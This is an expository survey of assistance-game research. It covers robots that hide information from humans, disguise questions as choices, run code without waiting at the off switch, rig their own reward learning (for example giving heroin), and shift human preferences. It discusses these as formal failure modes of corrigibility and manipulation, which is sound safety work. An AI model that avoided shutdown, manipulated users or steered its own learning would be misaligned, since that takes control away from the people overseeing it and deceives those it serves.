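A robot's action *interferes with observations* if the robot could have taken another action that has the same effect on the world and the reward but gives the human strictly more information. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who received the first could produce the second from it without knowing the true state. Formally, there must be a rule F, possibly a random one, such that

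Q(o′ | s) = Σₒ F(o′ | o) P(o | s) for every state s,

where P gives the probabilities of the first signal and Q those of the second. For example, anyone with a sharp photograph can make a blurred copy, but nobody can recover the sharp one from the blur.

In the simplest case, the robot has a reason to share information. It installs software on a remote machine, which works half the time, and it can choose whether to turn on logging. The human decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when it will work and gets 0.5 on average. The optimal robot therefore turns logging on, although half the time the log will show that the installation failed. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human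 ratings, where earlier work had found an incentive to hide error messages.

They prove that, in general, when the robot has no private information, meaning that the human could work out everything the robot sees from what she sees herself, the game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot never takes an interfering action. If an optimal robot does hide something, it can take the open action instead, and the human can ignore the extra information and act as she would have without it, for the same reward. This works because she knows what the robot sees, so she can tell when it would have hidden something.

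### Hiding options to give advice

The argument fails if the robot knows something the human doesn't. In the paper's main example, the human asks her computer for a list of ten versions of a program. Only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with her other software. The robot alone sees which are compatible. It can't send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. She then picks one of the remaining versions and gets a reward of 1 if it is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

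The example still works with only two versions, both available but only one compatible. If the robot shows both, the human picks the right one half the time. If it removes the incompatible one, she is right every time. In the ten-version game, she chooses correctly about 53% of the time from a full list and every time from a list without the incompatible versions. Every optimal pair of policies therefore has a robot that interferes. The human can take the shortened list at face value and pick anything on it, without learning a code. θ has only one possible value in this game, so the robot already knows what she wants. It interferes because it has no other way to tell her which versions are compatible.

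Emmons and colleagues prove that if the robot can send the human everything it sees without penalty, some optimal pair of human and robot policies involves no interference with the human's observations. They don't think this rules out a need for interference in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

### Why free information can still seem to hurt

The off-switch game relies on the theorem that free information never makes a sensible decision-maker worse off on average. The version list seems to break this rule, because the human does better with a shorter list.

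The rule that having more information can't hurt applies to one person using a source that works in a fixed way, because she can always ignore it. When the source is another player, what she learns also depends on how that player decides what to show. If the robot always shows the full list, a version's presence means only that it is available. If the robot removes incompatible versions and she knows this, a version's presence means that it is both available and compatible, so she learns more of what she needs from the shorter list.

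So Emmons and colleagues add a second definition, for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the robot could have followed another rule that had the same effects on the world and the reward but told the human strictly more, given that she knows which rule it follows. By this definition, removing the incompatible versions is not interference. They prove that every POAG has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot doesn't interfere at the policy level. As before, they switch to the more informative robot policy and let the human ignore the extra information. There may be infinitely many policies, each more informative than the last, so they choose the optimal one that leaves her least uncertain about the state.

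The theorem extends the old rule to two players who want the same thing, but it guarantees only that at least one such pair exists. In that pair, the human may have to interpret the robot's behaviour in ways that no real person would. The policy-level definition of interference is also very broad. It counts a robot as interfering if it knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle, because trying it in front of the human would have shown her that the door was locked.

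### A question disguised as a choice

The robot may also want to learn from the human. In another example, she picks one of two computers for a job. Each is built around either graphics chips or ordinary processors from Intel or AMD. She has a strong preference between graphics chips and ordinary processors and a weak one between Intel and AMD, and the robot knows neither. Her pick is worth 1 if it suits her and 0 if not. The robot must later choose between graphics chips and ordinary processors for her, which is worth 10 if it picks the type she prefers and 0 if not.

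Suppose both computers on offer have ordinary processors. If the robot shows her the truth, she picks the make she prefers and gets 1. But her pick doesn't reveal whether she wants graphics chips, her main preference, so the robot has to guess later and earns 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the robot makes one of the computers look as if it had graphics chips, her pick reveals whether she wants them. She gets the make she likes only half the time, but the robot is then sure of earning 10, for an average total of 10.5.

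In the 2016 office-supplies example, the robot did worse by forcing the human's choice because that destroyed information about θ. Here, her honest choice carries no information about the preference that matters, so the robot can gain some by interfering. It still can't shift its average estimate of θ in a direction it favours, but it interferes to make the estimate more accurate.

This game also has an optimal pair without interference, but the human would have to pick the first computer to signal "graphics chips" and the second to signal "ordinary processors", regardless of which she prefers. Emmons and colleagues rule this out as implausible. They prove that if both players can send each other messages freely, there is an optimal pair in which the human behaves naturally and the robot doesn't interfere. In the example, the robot would ask, she would pick the make she likes, and the total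 would be 11. Interference is therefore worth using only when asking is impossible or burdensome. They study it because a robot with many decisions to make can't keep stopping her to ask.

Roboticists are working on machines that get people to reveal information in a similar way. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses games of hide-and-seek in which a robot seeker tries to get the hider to give away its strategy. In one setting, a researcher steered the hider while seeing only a camera feed and a map. The players in hide-and-seek have opposite aims, so the result doesn't show how a robot would treat someone it was helping.

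### Sparing the human a hard choice

The robot has another reason to interfere with the human's observations when she is noisily rational, even if neither player has private information. Suppose she has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The robot can show her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a summary that identifies only the better setting.

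With the summary, she compares 0 with an average of 4 and picks the wrong setting 1.8% of the time. With the manual, she makes almost no mistakes when the better setting is worth 7, but when it is worth 1 she picks the wrong one 27% of the time. She averages 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the robot shows her the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that a game of this kind exists for every level of error above zero.

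They explain that a long manual is easier to misread. But in their mathematics, the human understands the manual perfectly and errs because the stakes are small. A real person who had just read that one setting is better would be unlikely to pick the other a quarter of the time. People may well do better with summaries, but the example is weak evidence that they do.

The effect also depends on how error-prone she is, in an unexpected direction. In this example the summary is better only if β is below about 1.3, so a more careless human does better with the manual. Emmons and colleagues prove that this is general for a single decision. Very error-prone people always do at least as well with more information. For nearly rational people, information that says only how much better the best option is does slight harm. (They print the second result with its inequality reversed, but their proof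 gives this direction.)

They then ran a simulation that combines private information with human error. There are five products, each with two random scores between 0 and 1, and a product's value is the sum of its scores. The human sees one score for each product, and the robot sees the other score for some of them. The robot can hide any of the products. The human then picks one of the rest, usually one for which she sees a high score, and both players receive its value. They averaged the results of 30,000 games for each setting.

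When the robot saw its score for two of the five products and the human chose almost at random, the robot did best by hiding four products, in effect choosing for her. When she chose completely at random, this raised the average value from 1.00 to 1.21. When she always picked the highest visible score, the best policy was to hide one product, which raised the average only from 1.33 to 1.35. Hiding four would have lowered it to 1.21, because her knowledge would have gone unused. A robot that saw none of its scores had no reason to hide anything, and one that saw more of them had reason to hide more products. The human was simulated, and the simulation did not have her consider why products were missing.

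### Avoiding the switch when the human is rational

If the human is perfectly rational and both players see the same facts about everything but U, the robot never has a reason to disable its off switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that they see the same facts and gives each player its own observation of the state. The robot then has the same three choices as in the original game, and asking the human still carries no penalty.

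In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or version 2.0, and only she knows which. The robot has code that is equally likely to be written for either version, and only the robot knows which. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
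| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human presses the off switch. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she allows it. The average payoff over the four cases is 1. The optimal robot waits when it has new code but runs old code without asking, which raises the average to 7/4.

The human decides correctly given what she knows. But the robot knows that the code is old, and in that case both of her decisions are wrong. She would stop it on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and allow it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. The robot therefore has reason not to defer to her, as with the toddler in the self-driving car, even though she is rational and only lacks a fact.

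Garber and colleagues also show when the robot can still defer. If the robot's observation adds no information about the state to the human's, there is an optimal pair in which the robot always waits. This result covers the original game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and it requires only that the human know whatever the robot knows. If instead her observation adds nothing to the robot's, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits. If the robot can tell her everything it sees, there is again an optimal pair in which it always waits. In the file example, this would raise the payoff to 2, because she would stop only the two harmful runs.

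### Why a better-informed human may get less deference

Telling the human more does not always make the robot defer more, as a variant of the file example shows. In this variant, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the digit is 1, running the code has a negative average payoff whichever type of code it is, so she stops it. If the digit is 2, she allows it. The robot's best policy is to wait for her decision every time, and the average payoff is 1.

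If she can see the full version number, she still stops the code on version 1.0 but allows it on 1.1, because the average of −2 and +3 is positive. Allowing it on 1.1 is right for code B and wrong for code A. With code A, waiting is now worth 1/3 on average and running it at once is worth 2/3, so the robot runs it without asking. With code B, it waits. The average payoff rises to 4/3, but she no longer has control in half the cases. If a designer forced the robot to wait every time, the average payoff would be 7/6, which is more than she got with less information but less than the optimal 4/3.

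Giving the robot less information can also make it defer to the human less often. In another example, a robot that can tell whether a programmer's code has few, some or many bugs waits for her decision unless there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

Messages can have an even larger effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the robot makes one of three possible observations. If it can't send messages, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it waits only after either of two observations, which can be made as rare as one likes, and otherwise acts alone. If it can send one of three messages, one for each observation, it always waits again. So a designer who lets a robot communicate slightly more could end up with one that almost never waits.

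Giving either player more information never lowers the shared payoff of an optimal pair of policies, provided that "less information" means adding noise to each player's observations separately. Combining the observations can raise the payoff. In one example, an action is good only when two numbers differ, and each player sees one of them. If the human is instead told only whether the numbers differ, and the assistant sees nothing, the payoff rises from 3/4 to 1.

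Both players also have to want the same thing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI that advises a defender who faces an attacker. In some games the AI helps the defender only if it reveals selected facts rather than everything it knows. In others, having an informed AI leaves the defender worse off, because the attacker expects the AI's advice and acts differently.

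The payoff guarantee also depends on the human drawing the right conclusion when the robot waits. Some people will decide using only what they can see for themselves. Garber and colleagues show that giving such a human more information can lower the payoff, and the robot then has a reason to withhold it. In both file examples, this human makes the same decisions as the fully rational one, so the robot avoids the switch in the same cases. It therefore avoids the switch at least partly because it expects her to decide badly, and not only to send her a signal.

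If the payoff is really what she wants, the robot's avoidance is good for her by definition. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, in which case a designer might prefer a lower payoff and a working switch. They leave open how often cases like theirs occur in practice. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a related game in which asking the human lowers the payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* accepts a lower payoff to keep the switch working, and proves its single-round result in an adapted version of Garber's game. Its robot ranks waiting above the task, so in the file example it would give up the extra 3/4 of a point unless it could tell her which code it had.

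### Which of these acts are manipulation

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". They point out that a human who knows the robot's policy can work out what a gap in her observations might mean. She is less certain than she could be, but her probabilities are still correct. This defence doesn't cover a human who assumes the version list is complete. She picks a version that works, but she believes the missing ones are unavailable, and she may repeat this to a colleague.

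A fairer test of manipulation is whether she would have made the same choice if she had known everything the robot knew. By this test, neither removing incompatible versions nor showing her the summary is manipulation, because both lead her to the option she would have picked with all the facts. Running old code without asking isn't manipulation either. It may be objectionable because it takes a decision away from her, but it doesn't influence any decision she makes.

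Disguising the question is manipulation if she doesn't know the robot does it. She picks a computer because of a false description, and with the true one she would have picked the make she liked. The robot does this for her benefit and gains 4.5 points, but she did not agree to the trade. Hiding four products out of five is also manipulation, because the robot never sees her scores and may well have hidden the product she would have chosen. If it told her it had narrowed the list, she could ask for the rest.

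The test depends on the robot's beliefs being correct. If it is wrong about which versions are compatible, the shortened list leads her to one that fails, and she can't see that there was a better one. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they have hidden something and let the user override that choice. She could then recover from the robot's mistakes and still benefit from the shortened list when it is right.

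## The child who chooses which parent to ask: learning processes a robot can steer

In all the games so far, the human's preferences were fixed before the robot acted, and the robot only had to learn them. A few months after the assistance game appeared, Armstrong (2016) objected in a forum post, *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, that human preferences are not already settled in this way. The debate that followed continued on and off until 2020, when he and three co-authors published definitions that distinguish learners that can steer their own learning from those that can't.

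Armstrong began by noting that the game describes the human only as somebody who knows θ and acts on it. To learn from a real person, the robot also needs a theory of her biases, and many theories fit the same behaviour, as Armstrong later proved with Mindermann. The robot might even treat the hypothalamus, a small region of the brain that regulates hunger and other drives, as the person and the rest of her brain as noise. People also haven't settled many questions the robot would have to answer, such as how to weigh what they say they want against what they choose. The robot would therefore have to construct part of θ, and Armstrong expected it to get the person to confirm whichever θ was easiest to satisfy.

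Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under Armstrong's post that he couldn't construct any Bayesian agent that would behave like this. If her values are a hidden fact, fixed before the agent first acts, and her words and choices depend on that fact, then, as in the office-supplies game, the agent can't expect to push its estimate of her values in a chosen direction. Christiano saw only two ways manipulation could arise. The designers could write down directly how the agent should change its estimate after each observation, without modeling how her values produce what it observes. Or they could use a model in which the agent's actions change her values. He didn't expect anyone to do either.

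### What the customer says and what she wants

Christiano's own example, in a post on the explanatory site Arbital, is a delivery robot that assigns a 60% chance to the customer wanting her parcel at home and a 40% chance to her wanting it at the office. One route to her home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch. Like the naïve agent in the cake-or-death puzzle, a robot that judges the future by its current best guess of what she wants will take a detour to avoid hearing from her.

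The post offers two remedies. The robot can learn what people think of its methods as well as its results, and they would surely object to a robot that avoided them. Or the designers can permanently define the robot's goal as whatever she turns out to want, given everything the robot will ever observe, which makes the right address a question of fact.

Armstrong replied that a fixed definition can still leave the robot room to steer. He added an energy penalty for the trip to the office. Suppose the right address is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.3. If the robot asks an honest question and follows the answer, it earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 on average. If "she wants it at home" is defined as "she says 'home' if the robot asks", a robot that can trick or bully her into saying "home" will do so, because that guarantees it 1. Suppose instead that the definition refers to a wish she already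 has, and that this wish causes her answer. The robot then learns nothing from a forced "home". It would deliver to her home on its 60% guess and earn 0.6 on average, so it does better to ask honestly.

Christiano thought anyone who wrote out the definition based on her answer would see how odd it was and drop it. Armstrong thought most proposals for value learning had this sort of flaw.

### One model of the human, or two

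A commenter posting as jessicata illustrated the disagreement with a numerical example. A robot believes there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, so giving it to her has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The robot also assumes that she will report her taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has had any heroin. It would learn no more from her answer afterwards than from her answer now, so it doesn't give her any.

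The robot behaves differently if it predicts her answer with one model and interprets the answer with another. Suppose it knows that anyone who has had heroin asks for more. It predicts that she will say yes and that its 80% formula will then give a probability of 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, that she likes heroin. Under that future estimate, giving her heroin is worth about 2.3.

The robot that pulled the lever in the office-supplies example had the same fault. If it had believed that the human chose freely with the lever pulled, it would have expected the lever to make no difference and had no reason to pull it. Jessicata found the two-model design strange and knew of nobody who had proposed it. Christiano asked why a robot with a good model of the human's behaviour would use a worse one to interpret that behaviour.

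Armstrong answered that his robot has a single, consistent set of beliefs. It assumes that people always act on their preferences, and it knows that a person will refuse heroin if someone asks her first but will want more if someone forces it on her. One preference fits both facts: she wants no heroin unless somebody forces it on her, and then she wants it. In the same way, a robot that takes everyone to be sincere may hear a woman with a gun to her head say that she is perfectly happy, and it will conclude that she likes people threatening her. In neither case does the robot push its estimate of θ. It picks the circumstances in which the θ it believes in is cheap to satisfy. (Armstrong and Mindermann later gave a preference of this kind the small probability ε in their example of drugs and propaganda.)

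Both sides agreed that, mathematically, an agent can't steer its learning if a person's values are fixed beforehand and it has the right account of how they produce her behaviour. Christiano doubted that anyone would construct a good enough account. The two sides disagreed about what happens without one. Christiano expected the agent to make mistakes, like any agent with a bad model, but not to seek out particular ones. Armstrong expected the mistakes to favour whatever was easy to supply. I think Christiano has the stronger case as far as the definitions go, since an agent with one set of beliefs never expects to gain by shifting them.

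That hardly helps the person in the example, because a robot that believes in the conditional preference treats her the same way as a robot that set out to addict her.

A robot that assumes the person already knows θ may also stop asking too soon. In the forum post *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*, an AI asks someone what she really wants. She says money, the AI asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. If she knows θ, the AI has nothing left to ask and starts maximising her money. If she has only a set of partial ideas about what she wants, each reliable in familiar situations, the AI should keep asking. It could ask whether she would still want the money if she couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised her.

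Christiano got the impression from a conversation with Russell that Russell's answer to this was to have an AI learn people's preferences about how to think through moral questions, and then do the thinking in the way they endorse. This gives the robot a fixed θ to learn, provided that people's views on how to deliberate don't change while the robot is helping them deliberate.

### One rule and three sets of expectations

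*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions of the behaviour Armstrong had been objecting to. It studies agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Bankers earn reward more easily, so the child gets 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor".

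A *learning process* here is a rule that assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R, given the agent's history h of actions and observations. The agent chooses its policy to score as highly as possible under whatever reward function it ends up with.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world. More exactly, there must be a way to assign reward functions to possible worlds w, with no reference to what the agent does, such that

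P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) P(w | h),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. The agent's actions can then affect how much it finds out about w, but not which reward function is right in each world.

A learning process is *unriggable* if, from every point in the agent's history, the agent's choice of policy does not affect the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it may end up with. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Armstrong's 2015 condition is similar, but it concerns the probability of each candidate reward function rather than their average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that the assistance-game robot can't expect its actions to shift its own estimate in a particular direction.

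The child's rule falls into a different class depending on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child expects | Average result of asking the mother | Average result of asking the father | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | unriggable but influenceable |
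| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | banker | doctor | riggable |

If the parents agree, the world has already settled which career is right, and the child finds out by asking either of them.

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't expect to shift the odds by choosing whom to ask. But the answer doesn't reveal a fact about the world. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father would say, so banking must be right in this world. A child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so by the same reasoning medicine must be right in this world too. No assignment of careers to worlds can satisfy both requirements.

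If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent with an unriggable learning process can still gain by interfering with it. Suppose an agent is about to play chess and a coin toss decides both its side and its goal. On heads it plays White and scores 1 if White wins. On tails it plays Black and scores 1 if Black wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the goals but not the sides. It has an even chance of getting each goal whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But if it presses the switch, it will play White and score 1 if Black wins, or the reverse. Losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent presses the switch.

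The average doesn't capture this because it leaves out which goal goes with which side. Armstrong's 2015 agent exploited the same gap when it avoided a reliable source while its odds stayed at 50–50. Under his 2016 post, Armstrong also credits jessicata with the example of an AI that forces a person to answer a question at random. The AI's average estimate stays the same, but the AI learns nothing about the person.

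Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two good properties, unriggability and uninfluenceability, are partly equivalent. For every unriggable learning process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined on a large enough set of possible worlds, that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every history. An agent would therefore behave the same way under either.

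The child with independent parents shows what this takes. If both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. If both would say "doctor", the weights are swapped, and if they would disagree, the right one is half the banker's plus half the doctor's. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell whether the father would agree. The average of the two possibilities is the banker's reward function, as the original rule requires.

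The same construction works for the chess game, but it needs worlds in which pressing the switch would change how the coin lands. If the coin would land heads either way, the goal is an even mixture of a White win and a Black win. If it would land heads with the switch untouched and tails with it pressed, the goal is one and a half times a White win minus half a Black win. Nobody would choose these goals, and the agent still throws the game. So a designer who makes a process uninfluenceable also has to choose sensible facts for the reward function to depend on.

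### Nine against one

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 whichever career is right. Asking her is worth 10 − 1 = 9 by the banker's reward function, and asking the father is worth 1 by the doctor's, so the child asks the mother. But by the banker's reward function, asking the father and then becoming a banker would be worth 10, and by the doctor's, asking the mother and then becoming a doctor would be worth 0. Asking the mother is therefore worse by both reward functions, and the child prefers it only because it compares a score from one with a score from the other.

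Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* if another policy is certain to score higher on every reward function the process could learn. They prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never follows such a policy. For each reward function, they set a threshold between the lowest score the better policy can get and the highest score the worse policy can get, so the better policy always exceeds it and the worse one never does. Both policies lead to the same average reward function, so the average threshold is also the same for both, and the better policy must score higher on average.

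The theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if one could replace its candidate reward functions, without changing the rest of its structure, so that the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty. The child loses nothing by asking the mother, but changing only the rewards could make the child sacrifice reward. A designer therefore can't show that a riggable process is safe by checking that the agent behaves well with one set of rewards.

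### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with a reward function written on paper in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that was written there an hour ago cannot change it, but one told to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour can write its own. The designers can instead tell the agent to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

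To apply this generally, the designers choose a default policy. For each possible world, the agent works out which reward function it would have ended up with by following the default there. That reward function depends on the world and the default, but not on what the agent actually does, so the process meets the definition of uninfluenceable. The agent still has a reason to investigate, because it doesn't know which world it is in.

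### The child on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a four-by-three grid. The agent starts with a pile of money to its north and a stethoscope to its south. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's, and every move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent continues to assign equal probability to the two reward functions.

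The standard agent follows the answer of the first parent it asks. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so it treats whatever she would say as the right career. The researchers score both agents against her answer. Each agent learned its policy by trial and error, and the researchers repeated every set-up 1,000 times.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own lights | Its true score | The counterfactual agent's score |
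|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, either equally likely | asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

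In the first row, the standard agent can predict that the mother will say "banker", but it becomes certain only after hearing her answer, so it spends four extra moves to ask her. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them, because it would then have to settle for the stethoscope. By not asking, it stays at even odds and values the money at half of 10, less 0.1 for the move, although it could predict the answer that would make the money worthless. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer. Half the time the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then gets −0.3 by her standard, which lowers its average to 2.45.

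The scores can be worked out by counting moves, so the experiment mainly shows that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these bad policies without anyone programming them in. The scores in the row with independent answers also depend on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent would earn 5.2 and the counterfactual agent 2.25. The child's rule gives neither parent priority, and the standard agent takes advantage of this by making the choice itself. The default policy prevents this by fixing the choice in advance.

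### What the repair costs

How well the counterfactual agent behaves depends on its default. If the default were to go straight to the money, it would not involve asking anyone, so the agent's reward function would stay at half banker and half doctor in every world. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent would take the money, as the standard agent does.

The designers must also define the counterfactual precisely enough for a machine to work out, which in the child's case requires definitions of "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues note that such definitions can run into the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a machine's symbols come to refer to things in the world, and they leave it unsolved.

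A counterfactual of this kind also excludes what a person learns with the agent's help. Suppose a woman would have asked in writing for her savings to go into a certain fund, and the agent discovers that the fund is a fraud and tells her. The instructions she would have written without the agent still name the fund. Whether the agent follows them depends on whether the designers had her write down what she wanted the money for.

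The largest drawback of an unriggable learning process is that people can't revise it later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the modifications. Carey wanted people to be able to step in when a robot's prior or reward formula turned out to be wrong. If they do so by editing what the robot learns from, they give it a reason to influence their edits. But if they make the process uninfluenceable, they have to get everything right before they switch it on. Armstrong and colleagues hope later work will find a process that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

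They also give a purely algebraic repair, which adds a correction to the reward function after each action so that the average never changes. This can produce goals that nobody proposed. Suppose that a child can either become a banker without asking or ask a parent, who is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", and that the default is not to ask. After the correction, a child who asks and hears "banker" ends up with one and a half times the banker's reward function minus half the doctor's. A child who hears "doctor" ends up with half of each. The correction stops the child from rigging the process, but the answer "doctor" no longer gives the child the doctor's reward function.

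### The class of the 2016 game

The assistance game is uninfluenceable. Each possible world includes a value of θ, which fixes the right reward function in that world, and the robot estimates θ by applying Bayes' rule to the worlds that fit what it has seen. This matches the definition above, with θ in place of the parents' shared answer, so the game is also unriggable.

Rohin Shah, then a researcher in Russell's group, made the same point in May 2020. He was replying to Armstrong's post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, where Armstrong argued that a prior over preferences settles little because nearly all the difficulty lies in the rule that links behaviour to preferences. Shah claimed only that a robot that plays an assistance game optimally won't rig its learning, as judged by the game's own prior.

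Shah contrasted the assistance-game robot with a robot made of two parts: an estimator that applies a fixed rule to the human's behaviour, and a controller that maximises the reward the estimator reports. The controller can learn that heroin makes people ask for heroin, while the estimator still treats each request as a true preference, so the controller can get more reward by drugging the human. The assistance-game robot uses one set of beliefs for both jobs. If its model of the human is wrong, Shah wrote, it might give someone heroin to find out whether she likes it and wrongly conclude that she does, but it would not give her heroin in order to reach that conclusion.

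Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a design can look like an assistance game without being one. An agent that starts with even odds on whether cake or death is the right goal, and updates on what the programmer says, seems to have a prior and a learning rule. But it is riggable, because nothing ties the programmer's words to a fact that the agent can't affect.

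A robot is no longer uninfluenceable if its designers define θ by what the human will say later, as with the delivery robot, or edit the robot's prior while it runs. They may also split estimation from planning without intending to. AssistanceZero's posterior, for example, is only approximate, so its expected value need not equal the prior, and a planner that searches widely enough could find actions for which the errors raise its expected score.

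An action that changes what the human wants also takes the robot out of the class. Shah accepted that the game cannot represent a person who doesn't want heroin at the start of an episode but wants it later. He wrote that if this can happen in reality, the robot's policy will be suboptimal there.

Armstrong replied that a fixed θ rules out less than it seems to. Wanting food when you are hungry but not when you are full is one unchanging preference, and formally, so is wanting heroin only after somebody has forced it on you. He granted that the assistance game is slightly safer than plain inverse reinforcement learning, because the human can tell the robot in advance not to give her heroin. But a robot that can already predict everything she would say learns nothing from hearing it, so all that matters is how it interprets her.

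Some steering is welcome. An AI that knows an operation would help a patient, but can't operate without her consent, will try to persuade her. Someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and most people wouldn't mind an AI talking her into trying them. They would mind very much if it were heroin, yet the two cases have the same formal description. An AI that never influenced anyone's tastes would have to stop people from learning how tastes develop. Armstrong concluded that the designers have to build their own judgement of the difference into the rule that links behaviour to preferences. Shah replied that he had never claimed writing down an assistance game was enough to make a robot safe.

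## The conspiracy-feed example: preferences the AI can change

A person's preferences can change in two ways. *Drift* is change that would have happened without the robot, as when the coffee drinker loses her taste for coffee with age. *Influence* is change that the robot causes, as when it sweetens her drinks a little more each week until plain coffee tastes foul to her. The 2016 game allows neither, because θ is fixed. Later work lets θ change, and drift has proved much easier to handle than influence.

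### Preferences that drift

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues built drift into their repeated assistance game by giving the human a new θ in every round. θ can change by any amount between rounds, but the whole sequence is fixed before the first round, so neither player's actions can change what the human will want.

The guarantee of about 63% of the best joint plan's value holds under this condition. If the players also agree beforehand on a code, in which a string of human actions stands for a new assistant policy, the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly with √T instead of T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds would be 100 instead of 1,000. No fast algorithm can improve on the 63% unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most theorists doubt.

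An appendix drops the condition and lets an opponent choose each θ after seeing the play so far. Suppose that in each round she wants coffee, tea or water, and can signal only by putting out a mug or a glass. The assistant earns 1 for bringing the right drink. Whatever sequence the opponent picks, she will have wanted one of the drinks in no more than a third of the rounds. A plan that used one signal for each of the other two drinks would have been right in at least two-thirds of the rounds.

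The opponent can hold the actual players to half a point per round. They choose their plans separately, perhaps at random, and the opponent can work out from past play how likely they are to get each drink right. If coffee has a better than even chance, the assistant must read one of the signals as coffee more than half the time. If tea does too, the assistant must read the other signal as tea more than half the time. Neither signal is then read as water more than half the time, so the opponent makes her want water. However long they play, the players earn at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best plan. With N drinks and N − 1 signals, the loss is at least (N − 2)/2N per round, which approaches a half as N grows. With five or more drinks, the players can't guarantee even 63% of what the best plan earns.

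This opponent wants the players to fail. An assistant that shaped her preferences would want them to succeed, so it would push her preferences towards whatever it could easily supply. The measure of loss wouldn't reflect this, because it compares the players with the best plan for the preferences she ended up with. An assistant that put her off everything but water, and then brought water every morning, would have zero loss.

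### Bob's feed

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the AI's influence into the model itself. Russell and Dragan, two of the four people behind the 2016 game, are among the paper's authors. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) has states, actions, a set Θ of possible reward parameters and a reward function for each of them. Its transition function,

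T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

gives the probability of the next state and the next θ together, so an action can move both. Here θ covers anything in a person's mind that affects how she rates an outcome, including her beliefs and moods. The AI knows θ and knows how its actions change it. The uncertainty that made the 2016 robot cautious is absent, so anything that goes wrong here could also go wrong for a robot that had finished learning.

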